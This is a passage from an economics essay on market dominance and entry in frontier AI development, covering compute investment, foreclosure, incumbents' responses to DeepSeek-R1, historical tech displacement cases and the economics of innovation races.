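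Those figures describe capacity that Anthropic bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and far more is on its way. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. If it spent $103 billion a year on computing, it would need about $188 billion in annual revenue to keep that ratio. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. That is $67 billion a year, so annual revenue would have to reach 2.8 times that. This is a large bet, but a plausible one given that Anthropic's first-half revenue had just grown fourteenfold.

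OpenAI has also turned down some capacity. The Decoder reports that it rejected an expansion of its Texas data centre, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. A firm determined to keep others out might have taken these sites anyway, unless it expected to find cheaper ones.

Deterrence could still be a secondary motive. The incumbent in Dixit's model builds only 20% more capacity than it would without a threat of entry, and nobody can forecast demand for AI accurately enough to notice a difference of that size. But the motive is less likely in the current market, where several developers share the frontier. A developer that built extra capacity to keep newcomers out would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals, whereas a single dominant developer would keep the whole benefit.

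Large investments need not be meant to exclude rivals. In *Aggressive leaders*, Etro (2006) models markets that firms can freely enter and finds that a leader will still overinvest in cutting its costs, because this lets it charge less than its rivals. If AI developers build big data centres for this reason, the threat of entry lowers prices for customers without necessarily keeping entrants out.

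### Making inputs more expensive for others

A firm that buys computing capacity early can hurt later entrants without producing anything extra. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) traces the theory of raising rivals' costs to work by Salop and Scheffman in the 1980s. They showed how a firm can profit from making its competitors' inputs more expensive, without selling below cost.

Suppose the incumbent in Dixit's example builds its usual 30 units under an early contract at 30 each, and its order leaves suppliers so short that a later entrant must pay 36 each. Entry is then just unprofitable, and the incumbent keeps its full profit of 900. The 20% increase in the rival's capacity cost deters entry just as six extra units of the incumbent's capacity would. The incumbent prefers this to overbuilding if securing the contract adds less than 36 in total to its costs. Customers are worse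 off because they pay 70 per unit instead of 64.

Leading AI chips are scarce enough that building capacity early can put rivals at a disadvantage. Jing, who worked on an FTC investigation of the AI industry, writes in ProMarket that demand for Nvidia's high-end chips far exceeds supply. Electrical power is another bottleneck. In 2025, OpenAI searched the United States for sites of around a gigawatt where power would be available within two years. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, IBTimes UK reports. Until connections become easier to get, a developer that already has one has an advantage over a newcomer that must wait.

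But large orders also bring new supply. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had raised all the money for its current round of building for OpenAI (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026). *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a six-year contract under which TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, will supply 457 megawatts of capacity using AMD's chips. Such contracts help chipmakers other than Nvidia grow, which may benefit a later entrant, but OpenAI will be using this capacity for the next few years.

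Entrants would also find it harder to borrow. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that OpenAI tried to build its own data centers in 2025, but lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. A laboratory without OpenAI's revenue would need a partner with even stronger credit.

### Hardware that someone else can use

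A developer can rent out its chips, whereas Dixit assumed that capacity has no other use. The option to rent weakens the threat, because each chip used to fight an entrant earns no rent. In the example, the incumbent would use all 36 units against an entrant only if it could rent them out for no more than 6 each, a fifth of what they cost. At a higher rent, it would respond to entry by selling less and renting out the unused units, and the entrant would make a profit.

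A developer also needs its chips for research. Anthropic uses the same pool of computers for serving customers, training and research, so selling much more inference at low prices would slow its training and research. The extra capacity might instead deter entrants through research, if they expected it to produce models they couldn't match. Chips also lose value within a few years, so a developer relying on either threat would have to keep buying new ones.

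Cloud companies also make it harder for a dominant developer to block entrants by building capacity first, because they profit from renting computers to anyone who will pay, including developers that compete with their own models. The dominant developer couldn't cut off an entrant's supply unless it controlled most of the available computers or persuaded several cloud companies not to rent to the entrant.

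Jing worries about suppliers that compete with their customers. SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's research from how Anthropic uses the computers, or give it worse service at a critical moment. SpaceX might also compete less hard with Anthropic because Anthropic pays it so much. Nvidia could favour developers it has invested in when chips are short, though Jing knows of no public evidence that it has done so. American law would offer an excluded company limited help. She writes that since a 2004 Supreme Court decision, such a company has had to show that the supplier gave up profitable business only to harm competitors.

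The FTC found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic in effect tied the money to spending on the investors' own cloud services. That could take business away from smaller cloud providers, which entrants might later need. But OpenAI objected to the terms of its Microsoft deal, threatened antitrust action, and has since signed contracts with Amazon and several smaller suppliers. The Business Times' *OpenAI signs US$10 billion deal with Cerebras for AI computing* describes one of these contracts, which covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028.

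### Foreclosure through access to models

A developer can also disadvantage the companies that build on its models. Besanson models a provider that sells inference through an API and has its own application competing with its customers' applications. It might give those customers slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features. Economists call this foreclosure. The provider gains if users move to its own application, but it loses API fees if the customers give up or find another supplier. It gives rivals worse service than its own application if

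*αms*ᵤ(1 − *s*ᵤ + *s*) > *pρη*/*q*.

On the left, *α* is how much inference matters to an application's quality, *m* is the provider's margin on its own application, *s*ᵤ is that application's market share and *s* is each rival's share. On the right, *p* is the API price, *ρ* is the chance that a rival is in the market, *q* is the quality of the service the rival gets, and *η* is how strongly *ρ* depends on *q*.

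Suppose an application maker's API fees bring the provider $40 million a year in profit. Giving the application maker poor service would move some users to the provider's own application, which would be worth $15 million a year. But if the application maker left in response, the provider would lose the $40 million and gain nothing. Poor service is therefore profitable only if the chance that the application maker will leave is below about 27%. Software that makes it easy to switch between models raises that chance, which helps protect the application maker from poor service.

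Besanson also estimates the size of the gap in service at particular companies, on a scale from 0 to 1. He gives Google about 0.27, but his formula produces less than 0.09 when his own values for Google are used, whatever its market share. He calls the estimates illustrative, and they deserve little weight. He also says there was no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its coding tool, Claude Code, over rival tools built on its API.

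Besanson considers it a limitation that his model has only one provider, since today's customers can choose among several. That assumption is more realistic for a dominant developer. Such a developer might use poor service to hold back an application company that was earning enough to train its own models. This would be risky, because mistreated application companies would be natural first customers for a new laboratory.

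The provider can also keep its best model for a few partners. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, which by Besanson's estimate excluded 95% of its paying customers. He argues that ordinary competition doesn't erode the provider's advantage while it withholds the model. But the advantage lasts only until a rival sells an equally capable model, which on cyberattack tasks has recently taken about half a year. Besanson accepts that a restricted release can benefit society if the model is dangerous. He therefore wants conditions set in advance under which regulators would presume that a restriction is a genuine safety measure.

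## How incumbents responded to DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, an affiliate of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers). R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on mathematics and science tests and cost a small fraction as much. This was not a case of a new entrant threatening a monopoly, because DeepSeek was an existing company and OpenAI already had rivals. But few competitors have reached the frontier so suddenly and visibly, and the incumbents' responses are easy to date.

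### What R1 offered

DeepSeek's release notice (2025) set the API price at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which let anyone use, change and sell the model, and it explicitly allowed distillation. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the cost of renting chips therefore limited what any supplier could charge for using R1. An incumbent also could not outlast R1 and then raise its own prices again, because the model would have stayed available even if DeepSeek had closed.

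### The $5.6 million figure

The training cost that newspapers quoted was for V3, the model DeepSeek later turned into R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It says this excludes earlier research and experiments. A later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the additional training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, not counting trial runs on a smaller model.

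Data Center Dynamics notes that DeepSeek did not rent the 2,048 chips it used for V3's main training run. According to unconfirmed reports, the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, and Amodei estimates in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they cost about $1 billion. If the reports are right, the run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, so he had reason to play down R1, but he supports his argument with numbers. He thinks the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it worse by an amount equivalent to halving the training cost. A model that cost one-eighth as much as those models would therefore have been on trend. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that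 means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much, which is no faster than the trend. This conclusion depends on the fourfold figure, which is Amodei's guess.

### Why investors sold Nvidia

Share prices didn't move much until V3's cost had been public for about a month and R1 for a week. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American download chart, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that news outlets called this the biggest ever fall by an American company.

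Investors seem to have feared more for the companies that supply computing than for those that develop AI. Taboga finds that between the market closes on 24 and 27 January, Alphabet's share price fell 4.2% and Microsoft's 2.1%, while Amazon's rose 0.2% and Meta's 1.9%. Taboga does not claim that R1 caused these differences, because the four companies have large businesses outside AI, other companies were reporting earnings at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares.

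Demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Amodei had called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because developers usually spend any savings on a better model. In his example, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. If a new method halves the cost, a developer still spends $10 million or more, and gets a model that solves a larger share. If developers respond this way, cheaper training on its own would leave no extra money for safety.

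### What the incumbents did

The table lists the main steps over the next three months, including some that companies had probably decided on before R1.

| Date (2025) | Step | What changed | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Meta announces capital spending of $60–65 billion for the year | Spending, up | Probably |
| 27 January | Sam Altman says OpenAI will bring some releases forward | Release dates | No |
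| 29 January | Microsoft offers R1 on its cloud service | Choice of models | No |
| 29 January | Amodei argues for tighter controls on chip exports | Lobbying | Yes, he had argued for them weeks earlier |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, including to free users | Free access | The model, yes |
| 4 February | Google announces capital spending of about $75 billion | Spending, up | Unclear |
| 6 February | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Openness | Unclear |
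| 13 February | Baidu says its Ernie chatbot will be free from April | Price | Unclear |
| 24 February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its predecessor's price | No price change | Unclear |
| 31 March | OpenAI announces an open-weight model | Openness | Unclear |

Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" is the most direct evidence that R1 changed anyone's timetable. His post, quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, also praised R1 and welcomed the competition. He did not name the releases, but BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he meant the o3 models, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Windows Central reports that he also intended to continue the company's existing research plans.

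OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes this as a response to R1. But OpenAI had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, so R1 could have moved the date by only a few days. R1 may have had more influence on the decision to give free users access to o3-mini, which Altman announced three days after R1 came out.

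OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, but the model was already nearly ready when R1 came out, so the gap doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could build an answer to a new rival. A dominant developer with finished models in reserve could also respond to an entrant almost immediately, and an entrant that suspected this would expect less profit from entering the market.

OpenAI kept the price of o1 at $15 and $60, although Mercer and colleagues report that it cut prices twice within days of R1's release. To match R1's price, it would have had to cut o1's by 96%. Instead, OpenAI charged $1.10 and $4.40 for o3-mini, about double R1's price, which let it compete for customers who cared about cost without giving everyone else a discount. Anthropic also kept its price, at $3 and $15, when it replaced its model with a better one.

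Openness changed more clearly. Mercer and colleagues noted growing pressure on OpenAI to show users its models' reasoning, as R1 did, and OpenAI partly did so on 6 February. In August it published the weights of new language models for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. Taboga compares this with software companies that gave away one product and earned their money from related services. OpenAI could publish a small model with little harm to its main business, so doing so probably cost it less than a price war would have.

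Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began selling access to R1 within nine days. Like other cloud companies, it could profit from serving its partner's competitors.

No developer can be shown to have shortened its safety testing because of R1. OpenAI released o3-mini after R1, but Altman had written on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that outside safety researchers had tested the model and that OpenAI had settled on a final version. Safety documents came late for two other products. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent on 2 February and published the safety report on 25 February, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. Both companies had several other rivals, so the delays may have had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

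### Export controls and the distillation claim

In his essay, Amodei asked the American government to make entry harder for Chinese developers. He thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when training models to reason was new, developers were still spending little on it, and any company with a good base model could make large gains cheaply. Once this training cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, he expected fewer companies to keep up. He argued that developers would eventually need millions of chips, and that well-enforced export controls could stop Chinese companies from getting that many.

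He presents the controls as a matter of national security and denies that they are a way to avoid competition. Whatever the motive, they would raise costs for some of Anthropic's rivals. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), by contrast, suggests that scarce chips pushed Chinese engineers to use computing more efficiently, in which case the controls may have helped produce the entrant they were supposed to hold back.

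On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Mercer and colleagues, writing a few days later, found no further analysis or confirmation of this. DeepSeek says in the later version of its R1 paper that it did not intentionally add text generated by OpenAI's models during the cooldown phase, the last part of V3's initial training. This denial covers only deliberate use in that phase. DeepSeek accepts that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

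In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, alleging more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga describes the claims as contested, and no court has ruled on them. Because they came a year after R1, they can't establish how DeepSeek trained that model. If OpenAI's suspicion was correct, R1's cost was low partly because DeepSeek drew on work that OpenAI had paid for.

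### Reading a single case

Goolsbee and Syverson could compare hundreds of airline routes that Southwest threatened to enter with routes it did not. R1 reached the whole AI market, so we can't observe what OpenAI would have done without it. Prices were already falling and the American developers were competing with one another before R1, so a response that came days after it may have been in preparation for months.

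OpenAI's unchanged price for o1 is enough to show that a much cheaper rival of similar ability does not always force the incumbent to cut the price of its best product, at least not within three months. We can learn much less from this one case about how much R1 affected release dates or spending.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, offers a partial comparison. Moonshot charged $3 and $15, close to the leading developers' prices. Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6% over the days around the release, while those of two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga suggests that K3 was bad news mainly for companies that sold similar models and little else. Here too, an established developer responded with a product when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such occasions,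 but Taboga finds no public evidence of this.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek dominated the use of open-weight models at the end of 2024, but a year later no single model had more than 25% of that market, according to *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025). DeepSeek had opened the way for equally cheap competitors, and Alibaba and Moonshot had taken much of the market. R2, a successor that many people expected, had still not appeared in December 2025, according to *Yapay zeka savaşı kızışıyor* (Üren, 2025).

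The leading American developers lost little market share in the year after R1's release. Taboga estimates that closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI handled 64% of tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week of the release and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share had dropped to 23%, although the number of tokens they handled had grown nearly fortyfold since R1's release. Some customers switched entirely. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

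DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in preview in April 2026. A tester quoted in DT Next's *AI Hegemony* found it level with Moonshot's latest model, and both trailed the best American models at coding. An analyst quoted in *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) expected little reaction because investors had already accounted for cheap and capable Chinese models. V4 could run on chips from China's Huawei, which made DeepSeek less dependent on Nvidia.

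By October 2026, DeepSeek was the most used developer on OpenRouter, with 24.5% of requests in one week compared with 18.6% for OpenAI, according to Dong-A Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, DeepSeek would have earned about a tenth as much from input as OpenAI if every request were the same size. The article also reports that American companies were releasing cheaper models in response.

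DeepSeek has had to spend heavily to keep its customers. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek limited free use from 16 November because it was short of chips and data centres. The company had taken no outside investment before it raised about 150 billion yuan (roughly $20 billion) in 2026. The largest share is going into its own data centres.

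## How earlier dominant technology firms were displaced or stayed on top

DeepSeek's rivals have had less than two years to respond to R1, which is too short to show how long a dominant position can last. Older computing markets provide decades of evidence, and several of them had a single dominant company.

The table shows the number of years from a challenger's arrival until the incumbent lost control of its market. The dates are approximate because companies usually decline gradually.

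| Incumbent | Source of dominance | Challenger | What changed | Years | What the incumbent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, large business computers | Compatible machines, trusted sales force | Makers of minicomputers and workstations | Smaller computers became good enough for companies' main systems | About 15 | Mainframes |
| IBM, PCs | Its design became the standard | Makers of compatible PCs | Anyone could build on the same design | About 4 | A PC business, which it sold in 2005 |
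| AltaVista and Yahoo, web search | Early popularity | Google | Better results | About 5 | Yahoo's other services |
| Nokia and BlackBerry, smartphones | Distribution; secure email | Apple and Google | Touchscreens and app stores | About 4 | Network equipment; business software |
| Microsoft, PC operating systems | Most PC software needed Windows | Apple and Google, in phones | Phones took over many uses of the PC | Still leads on PCs | Windows and Office |
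| Intel, processors | Software written for its chips, advanced factories | Arm-based chips in phones, Nvidia in AI, AMD in PCs and servers | New devices, and better outside factories | Still leads in PCs | Most PC processors |
| Google, web search | Default agreements, volume of data | AI chatbots | People began asking chatbots instead | Still leads | About 90% of searches |

### Challengers that started somewhere else

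IBM dominated the market for the computers that large organisations used for their accounts and orders. Its System/360, launched in 1964, was a family of machines that ran the same programs, so a growing customer could buy a larger one without rewriting its software. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) reports that the family earned more than any other line of computers for over two decades. Customers who switched to a direct competitor would have to replace all their software, so the competitor's computers had to be good enough to make up for that.

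The companies that eventually weakened IBM first sold to customers outside its market. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers to engineers before entering IBM's market with its VAX computer, as many people at IBM had predicted. IBM responded with the 4300, which was only partly compatible with its mainframes and was priced between them and the VAX. Most customers preferred a competitor's machine. IBM could probably have charged less, but a cheaper 4300 would have taken sales from its own mainframes.

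The smartphone hurt several companies at once. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, but only a few percent by 2013. Microsoft had sold phone software for years but did not release a full competitor to the iPhone until 2010. It bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off roughly the whole purchase price a year later. Few phones ever used Intel's processors. Yet Microsoft and Intel kept earning large profits from PCs, because the phone makers had not offered a better PC.

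### Challengers that won in the old market

Three cases in the table don't fit this pattern. IBM's PC, launched in 1981, used parts that other companies could also buy. The official forecast was for sales of about 200,000, but the first models sold several million, and the PC division alone would have been the world's third-largest computer company. But competitors soon sold cheaper clones that ran the same programs. By 1986 these competitors led in hardware design, and from the early 1990s Microsoft's Windows set the industry's standard.

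Google also won in an existing market. Search engines were already free, so it could not undercut them, but its results were better and people could try it by typing a different web address. AMD, a longtime Intel rival, raised its share of server processors from almost nothing in 2017 to over a quarter by 2025, with chips that ran the same software as Intel's.

In all three cases, customers could switch without giving up much. By contrast, IBM's mainframe customers and Windows users would have had to replace their software, and challengers to IBM and Windows made progress mainly by serving new uses. Entrants therefore seem to need a new product category when switching is hard, while a better or cheaper version of the old product can be enough when switching is easy.

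### Why incumbents are slow to enter new markets

An incumbent that launches a new product may lose sales of its old one, which economists call cannibalization. But if a rival would otherwise launch the product, the incumbent would lose many of those sales anyway, so it has a reason to launch it first.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its old product. A new product costs 30 to launch, and only the first company to launch it can sell it. The incumbent would earn 120 from both products, or 90 after the launch cost, so without a rival it would not launch. An entrant would earn 50 from the new product and leave the incumbent with 40. An incumbent that expects this will launch first, because 90 is better than 40. The threat of entry therefore speeds up the new product and reduces the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 90.

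*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these motives using data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents generally adopted new designs later than entrants did. An earlier draft (Igami, 2013) estimated that cannibalization explained at least 51% of the difference in timing. Incumbents had strong reasons to move first and much lower costs than entrants, but these did not overcome their reluctance.

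Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) uses the same industry as its main example but offers a different explanation. Established companies listened to their best customers, who wanted more storage, and neglected smaller drives that held less. Newcomers sold the smaller drives for new kinds of computer, improved them and then took over the older market. Critics doubt that this happens often. The historian Jill Lepore pointed out in 2014 that Seagate, one of the supposedly displaced companies, had survived and prospered. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and found that only seven fitted every part of the theory.

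Bresnahan and colleagues think even a well-managed incumbent with the right technology may struggle, because its businesses have to share some assets. IBM's reputation with corporate customers helped it sell PCs at first. But mainframe customers expected careful, coordinated development, while the PC market rewarded speed and openness to other companies' products. IBM's chief executive protected the PC division from interference for its first few years. As the division grew, its conflicts with the mainframe business became more serious, and IBM put mainframes first.

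Microsoft made a similar choice. It built an internet group of more than 4,000 people and won the browser market, then folded the group back into the company and concentrated on PC software. Bresnahan and colleagues think Microsoft missed profitable opportunities on the internet as a result. They conclude that innovation may depend on new companies actually entering, because an incumbent that fears entry will not try everything the entrants would have tried.

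A dominant AI developer might have the same difficulty. If it were known for dependable models, it might hesitate to release a popular but unreliable new kind of agent under its own name. An entrant without that reputation would risk less by releasing one.

### Buying young rivals

Some incumbents have avoided displacement by buying a challenger while it was small. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examines drug companies that bought other companies' unfinished drugs. The buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it would have competed with one of their own. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the purchases in its sample were meant to end a competing project.

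A dominant firm's purchases may also discourage other startups. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue in *Kill Zone* (2020) that early users are reluctant to switch to a new service if they expect the incumbent to buy it and absorb its best features. The service then attracts fewer users and less investment. They found that venture investment in similar startups fell by over 40% compared with the rest of the software industry in the three years after large purchases by Google and Facebook. Other researchers have found that investment rises after such purchases, at least for a while, perhaps because investors see that they can sell to a large company.

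Mergers can also reverse the effects of earlier entry. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that about a dozen makers of hard disk drives merged into three over 20 years. They suggest, based on simulations, that regulators should block further mergers once an industry has five or fewer companies.

A dominant firm that buys some rivals can still face competition from others. The FTC sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that it had bought them to protect a monopoly. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, partly because TikTok had become a strong competitor. TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a large Chinese company that Meta could not easily have bought.

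### Microsoft's defence

Monopolists often argue in court that possible entrants keep them in check. Stefanadis notes that United Airlines made this argument in 1983 about its computer reservation system, and Microsoft made it when the American government sued it in 1998. Richard Schmalensee, an economist who testified for Microsoft, said that known and unknown competitors put "enormous pressure on Microsoft to price competitively and innovate aggressively".

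The courts found that Microsoft had monopoly power despite this pressure. They also found that it had set the price of Windows without considering what rivals charged. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the ruling that Microsoft had broken the law but overturned an order to break up the company, according to the California Lawyers Association.

Schmalensee may still have been partly right about prices, since Hall's model suggests that the threat of entry held them down while leaving Microsoft with large rents. But Microsoft also responded to the threat from Netscape in ways that did much less for customers. Netscape's browser could have become a base for programs that ran on any operating system, which would have made Windows less important. Microsoft gave its own browser away, but it also restricted how PC makers and internet providers could offer Netscape's, and the courts found many of those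 restrictions illegal. A dominant AI developer that feared a new kind of product might likewise put money and effort into keeping it from customers.

### Google and the chatbots

In 2024, in the government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google's share of searches had risen from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, even though any company was free to start a search engine. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the remedies.

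Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and about $20 billion to Apple alone in 2022. An Apple executive testified that he could not disagree with the finding that these payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Google therefore used part of its rents to make entry less attractive to one of the few companies that could afford it. A smaller entrant, Neeva, built a search engine around AI but left the market because it could not get enough distribution.

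No witness at the earlier trial had described generative AI as a near-term danger to search, but by the 2025 hearings on remedies it had become the main threat to Google's search business. An Apple executive testified that Google searches through Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. Google estimated that ChatGPT was receiving 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, while Google's own chatbot, Gemini, was receiving 140 million.

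Google had meanwhile put AI-written answers at the top of its search results, and searches in the United States had since grown by 1.5% to 2%. People still used search engines for most shopping queries, which bring in advertising money. The chatbots had pushed Google to change its product but had not yet taken much of its search business.

Mehta found that AI had not yet restored competition in search, since Microsoft's Bing had added AI without gaining market share. He still declined the government's request to ban Google's payments, mainly because a ban could badly hurt phone makers and small browser companies. Another reason was that he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

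In US v. Google, the judge banned exclusive agreements, allowed Google to attach conditions to its payments for only a year at a time, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies. Long contracts can help newcomers in Baumol's theory, but the judge found that Google's contracts had protected Google, because rivals could not get the default position until the contracts expired. *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the remedies still leave Google in an exceptional position to extend its search monopoly into AI.

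Both sides have appealed. Google says it won by offering a better product, and it wants the court to exclude AI companies from the shared data because, it argues, they are already succeeding without it (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). The Justice Department and the states have asked the appeals court to consider a payment ban (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). The states warn that Google could otherwise use its past gains to buy future default positions (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027, along with the FTC's appeal in the Meta case (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

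### The trouble with famous cases

These cases probably make dominance look more fragile than it is. Christensen chose disk drives because their generations passed quickly, much as geneticists study fruit flies. Bresnahan (2004), in *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry*, chose PCs because they offered a "marvelous opportunity" to study how new companies replace old ones. If 100 companies dominated their markets and ten lost them within 20 years, a book about those ten would make losing a market look typical, even though the other 90 kept theirs.

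Nokia, BlackBerry, Microsoft and Intel all lost ground because of the smartphone, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would. Histories of famous companies also leave out most entrants that failed, and those that never started because the incumbent looked too strong. The cases are therefore more useful for showing how displacement happens than for estimating how often it does.

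### What is different about AI models

Software developers can often switch to another AI model by changing a few lines of code and repeating their tests. In this respect, a dominant AI developer would be more like IBM in PCs than IBM in mainframes. A later entrant with a cheaper model could take its customers without inventing a new category of product. Switching could become harder if customers relied on AI agents that had learned their habits and were connected to all their systems.

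Ordinary users may already be less willing to switch. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, OpenAI estimated its share of American chatbot use at about 85% in December 2024. Yet a Google executive testified that no model ever showed a significant lead over the others, so ChatGPT's popularity seems to have depended on more than its model's quality.

Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, seem weaker in AI than in operating systems. People bought Windows because it ran many programs, and its growing number of users led software companies to write more. A language model can be useful even if no other company writes software for it. Google's advantage in search may be a closer comparison, because data from its many users helps it improve its results. An AI developer may also learn from its users, but the rapid progress of developers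 with far fewer users suggests that this has not been decisive so far.

AI models also replace one another much faster than phones did. Nokia's customers usually kept a phone for a year or two, while an AI developer can offer a new model to every customer on the day it is ready. This helps a challenger win customers quickly, but it also helps the incumbent respond. The risk of cannibalizing its own products may also deter an incumbent less in AI, since developers already replace their own best models every few months.

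A laboratory working on a completely different kind of AI would be more like the companies that displaced IBM and Nokia. If it succeeded, the dominant developer might keep selling language models at a profit, as Microsoft kept selling Windows, and could still pay for safety research. But it would no longer control when the most capable systems were released, and some of its research might not apply to them.

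## Whether the threat of entry makes a leader race

A developer that expects a challenger may rush out its next model instead of cutting the price of the current one. Customers might welcome the earlier release, but the developer could be saving time by shortening safety testing. Economists have debated since the 1960s how hard a monopolist works on new technology, and their answers depend on who else could invent it and how predictable the research is.

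### The replacement effect and the race for a patent

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist with no challengers has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive market. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect, and the disk drive makers' fear of cannibalising their own sales is an example.

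With the earlier demand curve, *P* = 100 − *Q*, and a process that costs 60 a unit, a monopolist charges 80 and earns 400 a year. A new process that costs 40 a unit would raise the monopolist's profit to 900, a gain of 500. If an outsider with exclusive rights to the new process competed against the monopolist's old one, it would have to charge just under 60. It would earn about 800, all of it a gain because the outsider has no existing profit to lose.

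Arrow assumed that nobody else could take the discovery from the monopolist. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery analysed what happens if an entrant can patent it first. If the entrant did so, the incumbent would lose all its customers to the entrant's lower price. The incumbent therefore compares a profit of 900 with the patent to no profit without it.

| The most each firm would pay per year | Cost falls from 60 to 40 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
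|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, if nobody else can get the process | 500 | 1,625 |
| Entrant | 800 | 2,025 |
| Incumbent, if the entrant would otherwise get it | 900 | 2,025 |

For the smaller improvement, the incumbent outbids the entrant because one seller earns more than two competing sellers do together. The larger improvement is what Arrow called a drastic innovation. Its owner would charge 55, which is less than the old process costs to run, so a firm using the old process could not compete and both firms value the patent equally. In both cases, the threat of entry makes the incumbent willing to spend more than it would without the threat.

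Gilbert notes that this result assumes the firm that spends most is almost certain to win, the patent keeps out everyone except users of the old technology, and there is no other way into the market. AI fits these assumptions badly, because followers match new models within months and a laboratory can try a different method.

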